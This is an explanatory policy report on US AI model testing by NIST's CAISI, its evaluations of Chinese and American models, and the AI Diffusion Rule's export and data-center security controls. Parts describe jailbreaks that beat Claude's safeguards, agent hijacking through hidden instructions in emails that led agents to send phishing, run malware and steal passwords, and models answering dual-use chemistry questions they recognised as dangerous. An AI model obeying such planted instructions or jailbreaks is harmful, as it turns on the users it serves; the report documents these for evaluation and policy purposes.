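Without the control group, the evaluators would have seen only the 36%, more than half of which had nothing to do with the model. But 50 people is not many. The usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 / 50 + 0.36 × 0.64 / 50) ≈ 0.17, or 17 points

The results are therefore consistent with anything from a slight handicap (−1 point) to an uplift of 33 points. A developer could truthfully announce that the trial had found "no statistically significant uplift", even though the model may have more than doubled a novice's chances of success. With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, the margin of error falls to about 9 points and the range narrows to 7 to 25 points, which excludes zero. Readers need to know the size of the trial to interpret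 such a result.

Cheating distorts the result too. If ten members of the control group secretly use the model at home and succeed as often as the treatment group, the expected control rate rises to

0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 36% = 23.2%

and the measured uplift falls from 16 points to under 13. The error makes the model look safer than it is. A similar problem arises when ordinary search engines include AI answers, because a control group with "only the internet" is then using AI as well. The evaluators have to decide whether they are comparing the model with no AI at all or with whatever the public already has, and the two comparisons can give very different answers.

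These trials are also slow. Recruiting 400 people and running weeks of laboratory work can take longer than the gap between one model release and the next. An evaluator might reasonably run cheap benchmarks on every model and save the trials for models with worryingly high scores, though this assumes that the benchmarks identify the models that need a trial.

### How voluntary guidance acquires force

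Government buyers can give this guidance some force. NIST reports that CAISI has a memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration, which does much of the government's buying, to support the evaluation of models for a federal platform called USAi. The memorandum gives companies that want federal customers a reason to care how CAISI tests, though it doesn't make AI 800-2 legally binding.

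Contracts can make NIST's voluntary guidance binding. A standard clause in Defense Department contracts requires companies that handle certain sensitive information to follow NIST's Special Publication 800-171, a set of security requirements. A contractor that falsely claims to comply can face a fraud suit. In 2025 the Georgia Tech Research Corporation agreed to pay $875,000 to settle such a suit over its cybersecurity, without admitting liability. Special Publication 800-171 concerns computer security in general, but the same mechanism would work for AI guidance.

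A state legislature can write NIST's guidance into law, as Texas did in an AI act that took effect on January 1, 2026. Under the act, a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defense if it substantially complies with the "most recent version" of NIST's generative AI profile or with another recognized framework. Because the act refers to the most recent version, NIST can change the defense by revising the profile, and the White House can change it by telling NIST what to delete from the profile.

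Federal agencies can also use NIST's work in their own rules. BIS did so in January 2025, when it included a federal security baseline drawn from NIST's control catalog among its conditions for certain data centers abroad.

### Is voluntary guidance enough?

Testing methods for AI change too quickly to fix in law, and this is probably the best reason to keep them voluntary. A regulation written in 2023 might have required benchmarks that every leading model now passes. Companies may also be more open with an agency that can't punish them, and CAISI needs that openness because it developed its benchmark guidance from work with them. But NIST can be slow too. AI 800-1 was still a draft more than two years after it was first published. Guidance that depends on industry's experience may also end up describing what the larger companies already do.

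A developer in a hurry can ignore these voluntary standards. It can skip the uplift trial, or run one with only twenty people and report that it found nothing. The contracts and statutes above partly address this problem, and even a purely voluntary method lets outsiders point out that twenty people were too few. But a buyer mainly protects itself. If the General Services Administration declines to buy a model that fails a test for help with biological weapons, the developer can still sell it to everyone else.

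There is also little evidence about whether AI standards work. In 2026 NIST published a report that sketches a way to find out whether a standard promotes innovation, reduces harm and increases public trust. GovCIO Media's *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards* describes the approach as a "theory of change", which traces the steps by which a standard should lead to results, and notes that AI standards often lack clear metrics. Comparing organizations that adopt the risk framework with those that don't would be a start, but careful organizations probably adopt it first, and they might have had fewer accidents anyway.

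## Testing models by agreement: from the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

NIST tests AI models as well as writing guidance on how to test them. It formally established the US AI Safety Institute in February 2024 to carry out part of Biden's executive order, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. A consortium that included Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Google supported the work. The institute needed developers' agreement to test their models before release.

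Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in August 2024. Each company's memorandum of understanding set terms for the institute to receive major new models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The companies and the institute would also jointly research how to evaluate the models' capabilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks.

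### A new name and new priorities

The institute's future became uncertain when Trump returned to office in January 2025. In late May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that an early draft of the renaming announcement left the institute's responsibilities largely unchanged. The name Lutnick announced in June, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, did not include "safety". According to CIO Dive, he complained that earlier officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". A week earlier, according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, he had described the center as a place where people could find out whether a model was safe, and added, "we're not going to regulate it".

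CAISI remained responsible for testing models for dangerous capabilities. Under its new instructions, it was also to assess foreign AI systems, track how widely people use them, report on the state of international competition, and represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. These instructions still apply after its second renaming, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

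Observers disagreed about how much had changed. In an opinion piece, Carvao (2025) saw a move away from long-term risk and public accountability toward innovation, speed and competitiveness. Chris MacKenzie saw the institute's core mission continuing under another name (in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Both were partly right, since the center kept testing American models before release, but the assessments it published after the change were mostly about Chinese models.

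On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements cover evaluations before release, assessments afterward and joint research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. They also allow testing in classified settings. CAISI had renegotiated its older agreements, which MeriTalk identified as those with Anthropic and OpenAI, to fit Lutnick's directions and the AI Action Plan. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

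### One evaluation from access to publication

The US institute and its British counterpart, now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), ran their first joint evaluation in autumn 2024, as EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute* notes. They tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Anthropic gave both institutes access before it released the model on October 22. Each ran its own tests in four areas: biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and how well the model's safeguards held up. They then ran some of the same tests on other models, including the earlier Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. The comparison gave a rough idea of the new model's marginal risk.

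On Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking exercises, the US institute found that the new Sonnet solved 32.5%, while the best reference model solved 35%. That is 13 exercises against 14. When the same institutes tested OpenAI's o1 that December, it solved 45%, or 18 exercises, against 14 for the best reference model. Four exercises out of 40 is a more interesting difference, though still a small one. (GPT-5, released the following summer, scored 73.5% in CAISI's tests.)

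The US institute tested Sonnet's safeguards with publicly available "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse, and most of them worked. The institutes gave Anthropic their findings before the model's release and published a joint report on November 19, four weeks after the release. They warned that they had limited time for testing.

Later pre-release evaluations have followed much the same course, but developers now often give CAISI versions with weaker safeguards or none, because evaluators can't tell from a refusal whether the model could have done the task. Specialists from other agencies can also take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes. In 2025 CAISI found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of the agent's session and act as the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed them within one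 business day.

The main difference is how much gets published. In 2024 the public could read about an American model's test results within weeks of its release. Most of the 40 evaluations that CAISI had completed by May 2026 have no public report, so outsiders can't tell what it found, what it asked developers to change, or whether they did.

### DeepSeek, Kimi and the choice of opponent

The AI Action Plan told CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. CAISI began with DeepSeek, whose R1 model had become popular worldwide in January 2025. In September it used 19 benchmarks to compare three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. Some of the benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and other agencies.

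NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model beat DeepSeek's best model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

These results depend heavily on the words "best American model". In December 2025 CAISI published scores on eight benchmarks for most of the same models and for Kimi K2 Thinking, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*. The number of benchmarks on which each Chinese model did better changes a great deal with the opponent:

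| Chinese model | Ahead of GPT-5 | Ahead of Opus 4 | Ahead of gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

A company that wants to run a model on its own servers would naturally compare the Chinese models with gpt-oss. Like them, and unlike GPT-5 and Opus 4, it is "open-weight", meaning that anyone can download the weights. DeepSeek V3.1 beat gpt-oss on everything except the two hacking benchmarks. CAISI's headline was accurate about the leading models, but a buyer choosing among open ones would have needed the detailed results in the table.

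CAISI rated Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, though only a modest improvement on V3.1. It also found that, in the month after release, users downloaded Kimi from the model-sharing site Hugging Face a tenth as often as R1 at the same age, and less than a twentieth as often as gpt-oss.

### How CAISI measures the gap in months

By May 2026 CAISI was combining its benchmarks into a single measure, using a method from educational testing called item response theory. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

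p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results at once, and converts the abilities to a scale on which 400 points mean ten times the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI tested in April 2026, got about 800 points, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 1,260, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026). The difference in odds is therefore

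10^((1,260 − 800) / 400) = 10^1.15 ≈ 14

On a task that DeepSeek V4 has a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 has a 93% chance (odds of about 14 to 1). Anthropic's Opus 4.6, at 999 points, has about a 76% chance.

CAISI then looked for the first American model to reach DeepSeek V4's level. This was roughly GPT-5, which was about eight months old, so CAISI put V4 eight months behind. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 was level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

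The six-month disagreement comes largely from the choice of benchmarks. DeepSeek V4 did slightly better than Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics contests and on a test of scientific reasoning. Opus 4.6 was well ahead on three other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What the model does | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench | Rewrites a program in another programming language | 60% | 44% |
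| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Solves abstract reasoning puzzles | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solves difficult hacking challenges | 46% | 32% |

CAISI keeps PortBench private, and few outsiders have seen the ARC-AGI-2 tasks. DeepSeek may have done better on the public benchmarks because its training data included their questions or very similar material. But the mathematics contests are also too easy to separate these models. All four that CAISI compared scored 90% or more, so DeepSeek could have matched the others without having seen the questions. The hacking result is weaker evidence than the other two because CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score from only some of the challenges.

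CAISI took reasonable precautions. It committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. It weighted five areas equally (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics). That choice is defensible, but someone who wanted a model only for science and mathematics would find a much smaller gap.

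CAISI also limits how much text a model may process when it works as an agent. It counts a word-like unit of text, or "token", in full when the model writes it, adds 23% of each distinct token it reads, and adds 2% of everything it reads, including repeats. An agent that writes 200,000 tokens and reads 500,000 distinct ones, going back over them until it has read 10 million in all, uses

200,000 + 0.23 × 500,000 + 0.02 × 10,000,000 = 515,000

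weighted tokens. That is slightly over the limit CAISI set for SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults, and about half the limit for PortBench. A stricter budget penalizes a model that gets there slowly. CAISI acknowledges that its SWE-Bench scores tend to be lower than other evaluators' and gives its token budget as one likely reason.

### The 2026 assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

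The gap looked smaller in July, when CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai had released on June 16. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) concluded that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It matched GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, overall and Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on cyber tasks. Z.ai had claimed that its coding ability fell between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but the results on PortBench, CAISI's private test, did not support this. GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%.

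CAISI and UK AISI then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 for cyberattack skills. They published the results in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23, a week after the model's release. One test used 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model had to build the most powerful attack it could. The leading models were able to run any code on the target, the worst outcome for a victim, in 20 of the 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 was not able to in any.

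Kimi K3 still scored 32% overall on this test, and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21% on the same benchmark two weeks earlier, so a difference of a few points between models shouldn't carry much weight.

The other test used a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. This shows that the model can do it, but one success in ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. CAISI and UK AISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once given a way in. They also noted that nobody was defending the simulated network and that its designers had built in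 a route for the attacker.

### Cost and security also depend on the comparison

In 2025 CAISI reported that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified it as GPT-5 mini, a small, cheap model. In 2026 CAISI gave more detail about how it chose the American model for its cost comparison. It excluded models that performed much worse than DeepSeek V4 or cost much more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. This time DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher than GPT-5.4 mini's.

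The range is wide partly because the two companies price tokens differently. DeepSeek charged more than twice as much as OpenAI for new input but only a fifth as much for input already stored. An agent that keeps returning to the same files may therefore be cheaper on DeepSeek V4, while one that reads a long document once may be cheaper on GPT-5.4 mini. CAISI also counted only tasks that both models solved, which leaves out the cost of failed attempts.

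DeepSeek did much worse in the 2025 security tests. CAISI tested "agent hijacking", in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents running on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. A gap that large is hard to attribute to the choice of American models for comparison.

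GLM-5.2 did better. CAISI tried 31 published hijacking attacks on it and none succeeded, though attacks tailored to it by an automated system worked more readily than on closed American models. It refused most of 30 plainly malicious cyber requests, but none of the ten tasks that involved building a working attack and had no stated malicious purpose. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail.

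In these safeguard tests, the American models had all their commercial safeguards, including separate filters that check requests and answers. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 without such filters, as a company would get it by downloading the weights. This is a fair comparison for someone deciding what to install, but because of the difference in filters, it can't establish which developer trained its model more carefully. The results for an open-weight model are also a best case, because anyone with the weights can train it to stop refusing requests.

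### DualChem and the AI Technology Evaluation

A public benchmark becomes less useful once its questions get into training data, so NIST has also been looking for tests that developers haven't seen. Scale AI published one such test, DualChem, on October 28, 2026. Scale built it with the center under a February 2025 research agreement, and the government chose chemistry as the subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

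DualChem has 600 questions about tasks such as designing and synthesizing molecules. The questions could come from a chemist with an ordinary job or from someone making a weapon, whereas most tests of this kind use obviously harmful requests. Expert reviewers judged how serious the risk was for each question. Scale ran about 30 leading models on the questions. They generally answered about half correctly, and the best scored roughly 67%.

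More worryingly, models often recognized that a question had a dangerous use and answered it anyway. Scale's researchers expected more refusals when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. Scale presents the benchmark as a way to study how much a novice could gain from a model, though measuring that would require an uplift trial. A model that scores 67% might even mislead a beginner into a failed synthesis.

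NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which opened in July 2026, also relies on hidden questions but has little to do with weapons. A different part of NIST, the Technology Test and Evaluation Division, runs it. Outside organizations supply a private dataset and a task, and developers volunteer their models, which NIST tests in an environment from which the data can't be removed. NIST's *FAQs* list the first three subjects as quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics data and events in video. NIST (2026) plans to expand from these three tests and one model's results to hundreds of tasks, and to publish a ranking with each model's name, score and margin of uncertainty. If developers take part, the public will be able to compare American models using government results, which CAISI's confidential testing doesn't allow.

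### The charge that the tests serve trade policy

Readers may suspect that CAISI's reports on Chinese models exist to help American companies sell. Lutnick encouraged this suspicion when CAISI published its DeepSeek evaluation, announcing that "American AI dominates" and calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The Commerce Department, which oversees CAISI, also promotes American technology abroad and decides which chips China may buy. The center's instructions mention international competition, and a measured gap of eight months is useful to anyone arguing about whether chip controls work.

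Some of the tests also look one-sided. CAISI checks whether models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, but it has published no matching measure of whether American models favor the US government's views. It found that DeepSeek's models repeated the party's talking points four times as often as American ones. It later found that Kimi K2 Thinking went along with about 26% of them in Chinese but 7% in English, which is useful to know, particularly for someone who plans to use the model in Chinese.

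The technical work is more credible than the press release. CAISI says it measures models independently, and it has published results that no trade official would have ordered. It found that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than its American rival on most tests and that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model in the world. CAISI also took steps that would have been pointless if it were trying to make Chinese models look bad. It ran them with their developers' recommended settings and tested GLM-5.2 with a special prompt from Z.ai. Without that prompt, the model's mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower.

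Bias is more likely in which results get published. Anyone can download China's open-weight models, so CAISI can test them without a contract and owes their developers no confidentiality. The American models it sees before release are covered by agreements that its critics can't inspect. The public record therefore shows many weaknesses in Chinese models and few in American ones, even if each report is sound. Readers can't correct for this by checking the statistics.

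The government limited the center's public reports in June 2026, although the two July assessments still came out. By November CAISI had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent director, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials also said the government had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared officials would soften or bury findings to please the industry. Others thought the White House connection might bring the center more influence and money. The center still issued guidance, including the November draft on measuring uplift.

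### What the center cannot do

CAISI can't require developers to provide their models. If Anthropic or Google DeepMind stopped giving it early access, the center could still test the public version after release, but the commercial safeguards would get in the way. NIST's announcement of the 2026 agreements also gives no minimum period for testing, so a developer racing its competitors might hand over a model only a few days before release and still count as cooperating.

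The center also cannot delay a release or require a fix. OpenAI chose to repair ChatGPT Agent quickly, but a company that disagreed with CAISI about a flaw could have left it unfixed. NIST's published terms give BIS no role in these agreements. If a test went badly, Commerce would have to act under some other law, as it did in June 2026, when BIS imposed an export control on an Anthropic model already on the market.

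The center has even less influence over Chinese developers. CAISI and UK AISI reported that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped the model from attempting cyberattacks. Its developer, Moonshot, planned to release the weights by July 27, four days after the two institutes published their results, and they could only ask it to wait.

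## The AI Diffusion Rule: controlling chips and model weights worldwide

On January 15, 2025, five days before President Biden left office, BIS published an export rule meant to control where companies could train and store the most powerful models. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a license to send advanced AI chips, or the weights of the most advanced closed models, to any country, but it exempted many buyers. BIS gave exporters until May 15 to comply and never enforced the rule.

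Earlier chip controls were meant to keep even small numbers of advanced chips out of China and a few dozen other countries. The new rule covered large clusters in the rest of the world. BIS pointed to reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries where the purchases needed no license. It also worried that someone could steal a model's weights and copy them endlessly. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) added a commercial aim, that the world's AI should run on "American rails".

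### Three groups of countries

The most favored group was the United States and 18 allies and partners. Twelve of these were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Norway and ten members of the European Union (Germany, France, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland). The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. A company located and headquartered in the group could buy chips without a license if it certified that it wouldn't pass them to companies from outside the group, or rent them to such companies for training controlled models.

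For Macau and the countries in Group D:5, including China, BIS kept its existing rules and its presumption of denial for applications. Buyers everywhere else faced limits on computing power. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* puts the number of countries under these limits at about 120.

BIS set the limits in TPP. The national limit was 790 million for all the chips it licensed to a country from 2025 to 2027. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so

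790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 49,900

or about 50,000 H100s. BIS would normally approve applications up to that point and deny them afterward. The other limits also come out as round numbers of H100s, which suggests that BIS chose them in chips and converted them later.

| Route for a capped country | What the limit applied to | TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, without a license | One buyer in one year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
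| Ordinary licenses | The whole country, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Ordinary licenses, after assurances from its government | The whole country, 2025–2027 | Up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| Authorized national operator, early 2025 | One company in one country | 633 million | 40,000 |
| Authorized national operator, 2027 | One company in one country | 5.064 billion | 320,000 |

A Polish company that wanted 10,000 H100s, for example, could not use the exception for small orders. It could apply for a license and use up a fifth of Poland's limit, or it could ask BIS to authorize it as a data center operator. BIS would then approve the company once instead of each shipment, and the company's chips would not count toward Poland's limit. By 2027 a single authorized operator could have had more than six times as many chips as BIS would license to everyone else in the country. The limits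 were partly a way of pushing large buyers into a program with security conditions.

Operators headquartered in the favored group could get a "universal" authorization to build almost anywhere outside Group D:5 and Macau. They could place at most 25% of their AI computing power in capped countries, and at most 7% in any one of them, and American operators also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. A US cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s could have put the equivalent of 70,000 in Poland, more than the whole national limit.

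The national limit was not especially strict. One developer running all 50,000 H100s at 40% of their peak could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about two months. BIS expected the leading developers to have moved well beyond that by 2027. It set the limits for national operators at roughly the cluster size it thought developers would have needed 12 months earlier to train the most advanced models. The small-order exception was much safer, since 1,700 H100s would need nearly five years for the same training run.

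### The control on model weights

The rule added an entry to the Commerce Control List, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. BIS took this threshold from the reporting requirement in Biden's 2023 order and used it to decide who needed a license. It called training compute a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance and promised to consider better measures. BIS left out models below the threshold because their weights were already on servers around the world and foreign developers had comparable models.

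BIS explained how to count the operations. For a simple model the formula is

operations = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D the amount of training data. Each item of data passes forward through the model, which takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, and the backward pass that adjusts the weights takes twice as many. A model with a trillion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would need 9 × 10^25 operations and escape the control. With 17 trillion tokens it would need 1.02 × 10^26 and be covered.

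Later fine-tuning also counted toward a model's total, and in some cases the training of other models did too. A developer can use a large model to generate training data for a smaller one, which then picks up much of the larger model's skill. If more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data from one closed model, the developer had to add the operations spent on training the closed model and generating the data. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations on unpublished data from a closed model trained with 8 × 10^25 would have counted as at least 1.3 × 10^26.

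Companies headquartered in the favored group could store controlled weights anywhere outside Group D:5 and Macau if the building met certain security conditions. For companies from capped countries, BIS would presume that license applications should be denied. The control also covered models trained abroad on chips under US jurisdiction. Regular employees of companies from the favored group were exempt from the deemed export rule, so a California laboratory would not have needed a license for its Chinese engineer to work on a model's weights. Using a model through an app or a programming interface required no license either.

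BIS left out open-weight models partly because the EAR already exempt published information. It added that no known open model had been trained with more than 10^26 operations and that the best ones were weaker than the best closed models. Small research groups and companies were also using open weights for safety research, cyberdefense and translation. BIS concluded that these benefits outweighed the risks "for now". A company that needed a license to send its weights to a customer in Poland could therefore publish them worldwide without one.

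A control on closed models makes little sense once anyone can download something better. BIS therefore wrote in its explanation that it would not require licenses for closed models less powerful than the best open one, but the legal text did not quite do this. It excluded a closed model only if its developer had used fewer operations than the most efficient published methods would need to match the best open model. Suppose those methods need 5 × 10^25 operations, and a clumsy developer spends 1.2 × 10^26 on a closed model that turns out worse. The exclusion doesn't help, because it reaches only models trained with fewer than 5 × 10^25 operations, which 4E091 didn't cover anyway. The worse model stays under control while people download the better one. (BIS also gave two figures for how much extra training an open model could get before the control applied, 2 × 10^25 operations in the explanation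 and 2.5 × 10^25 in the legal text.)

### Security conditions for data centers

The conditions for authorized operators filled several pages, and BIS took most of the technical ones from other agencies:

| Condition | Standard behind it | From NIST? |
|---|---|---|
| Computer security controls, which an accredited outside assessor checks every year | NIST's control catalog (SP 800-53) at the level of FedRAMP High, plus nine more controls | Yes |
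| Highest protection category for model weights | FIPS 199, a federal standard | Yes |
| No windows around the servers; guards or intrusion sensors, with a 15-minute response for the sensors | Defense Department building criteria, in part | No |
| Secure deployment of AI systems | Guidance from the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA | Not directly |
| Weights on dedicated machines, with limits on how fast data can leave | BIS's own text | No |
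| Staff vetting and a program against insider threats | Sanctions lists and a CISA guide | No |
| No ownership, control or influence from Group D:5 or Macau | Rules for contractors that handle classified information | No |
| Secure shipping and disposal; a count of chips in each building twice a year | BIS's own text | No |

Federal agencies approve cloud services through FedRAMP, and its High level is for their most sensitive unclassified data. Operators also had to avoid ties to the militaries and intelligence services of Group D:5 countries, stop depending on advanced chips from those countries, and keep their machines from being used for human rights abuses. They could not train a 4E091 model in a capped country without permission.

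The limit on how fast data can leave was meant to stop someone from copying a model's weights out little by little. If an interface was fast enough to leak all the weights within six months, the operator had to restrict it to a narrow set of reviewed functions. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 trillion bytes, and six months is about 15.8 million seconds:

2,000,000,000,000 ÷ 15,800,000 ≈ 127,000 bytes a second

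That is slower than most home internet connections, so nearly every useful interface to such a model would have needed the restrictions.

National operators also had to describe how they could show that their chips had not left the country. BIS suggested timing how long a machine takes to answer a nearby secure server. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the machine can't be more than 1,000 kilometers away. This test would detect a move from Poland to China but possibly not one from Poland to Belarus, which is also in Group D:5.

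### What BIS would have needed to know

To apply 4E091, BIS had to know how many operations had been used to train a model, and usually only the developer knows that. Developers could classify their own models. BIS could have compared their figures with the reports it had proposed to collect under the 2023 order, but Trump revoked that order five days after BIS published the new rule. The provision on synthetic data would have been even harder to check, because it depended on a developer's records of which models had generated which parts of the training data.

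The data center security requirements were the best-designed part of the rule. NIST had written the controls, private assessors already checked them for federal agencies, and BIS could withdraw the authorization of an operator that failed to meet them. BIS therefore didn't need many security engineers of its own for the baseline controls. It would have needed some for the conditions on model weights, because assessors who know federal cloud services may never have dealt with attempts to extract a model through its interface.

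BIS also needed to know how capable the best open model was, and it gave NIST's testing center a role in the export control. Exporters could rely on any technical opinions that the AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy published. The institute could have tested open models without their developers' permission, as it later did with DeepSeek's and Z.ai's. But the rule called for "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks" without naming them, and CAISI's later results for DeepSeek V4 depended heavily on which benchmarks it used. The measured ability would then have had to be converted into a number of training operations. CAISI's public evaluations don't attempt that conversion and instead express the gap in months.

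BIS expected the rule to add about 800 submissions, including applications and notices. Some would have been short, but an application from a data center operator would have covered its ownership, customers, suppliers, buildings and staff. BIS gave itself 30 days to decide on a complete application for universal authorization.

### Objections from chip makers and allies

Nvidia opposed the rule as soon as BIS announced it, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). The rule capped the company's sales in most of the world's countries. A broader objection was that a country that reached its limit might buy Chinese chips instead and keep buying them, which would undermine the goal of having the world's AI run on American technology. BIS answered that most orders would be small enough to need no license and that large buyers could apply for authorization.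 That was reasonable for a university that wanted 500 chips, but less convincing for a government planning a national AI industry, because BIS had not set the limits for the years after 2027.

Allied governments had reason to object to the list of favored countries. It included only ten of the European Union's 27 members, although the EU is a single market. A German company could have bought H100s freely but would have needed US permission to resell them to a company in Poland or Portugal, both members of NATO. Israel, Switzerland and Singapore were also among the capped countries. BIS said it had chosen countries that worked to prevent diversion and whose companies would use advanced AI to advance shared interests, but it published no findings on individual countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports protests from both industry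 and allies.

The case for worldwide licensing was stronger than the case for the rule's country list. BIS can't find diverted chips if it doesn't know who bought them, and under the rule it would have learned where large clusters were. BIS could have required notices and security conditions without sorting European allies into two classes.

BIS received 67 comments, according to its docket record (BIS, 2025). Comments were due on the day companies had to start complying.

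### Eighteen months of legal uncertainty

On May 13, 2025, two days before that date, Commerce announced that it had told its officials not to enforce the rule. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* quotes BIS as calling the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promising a much simpler one. Commerce also warned at the time, Nextgov reported, that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world would violate US export controls.

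The rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations because a press release can't repeal a regulation. BIS sent a replacement to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026). It withdrew the draft on March 13, according to the same site's *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). BIS had described its plan as a "more streamlined framework", but PYMNTS's *US Pulls Back Draft Regulation Targeting Global AI Chip Shipments* (2026) reported that the draft would have required US approval for advanced chip exports worldwide. If so, the draft kept the broadest feature of the rule it was meant to replace.

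In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, whether the May announcement was a rule. Agencies have to submit new rules to Congress before they take effect. Commerce replied that it had only begun rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule and told the public how it would use its discretion. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision of May 12, agreed that the planned rescission was not yet final. But it found that the blanket refusal to enforce was final and that Commerce should have submitted it to Congress. GAO contrasted the refusal with a draft that NIST had released for comment, which changed nobody's obligations. Commerce had weakened its case by telling GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace". GAO also confirmed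 that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect.

Companies therefore had to make "risk-based decisions", in the words of the law firm Pillsbury. A company that shipped 10,000 H100s to Poland in early 2026 without a license was breaking a rule that BIS had promised not to enforce, but a later administration might have decided to enforce it. The rule also created new license exceptions, and a company that relied on one couldn't be sure that BIS would still honor it.

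BIS planned to end the uncertainty by September 30, 2026, the last day of the fiscal year, according to Miller & Chevalier (2026). The formal rescission came seven weeks late, on November 19, in a rule that mainly deals with remote access to chips. According to a BIS press release (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote that rule.

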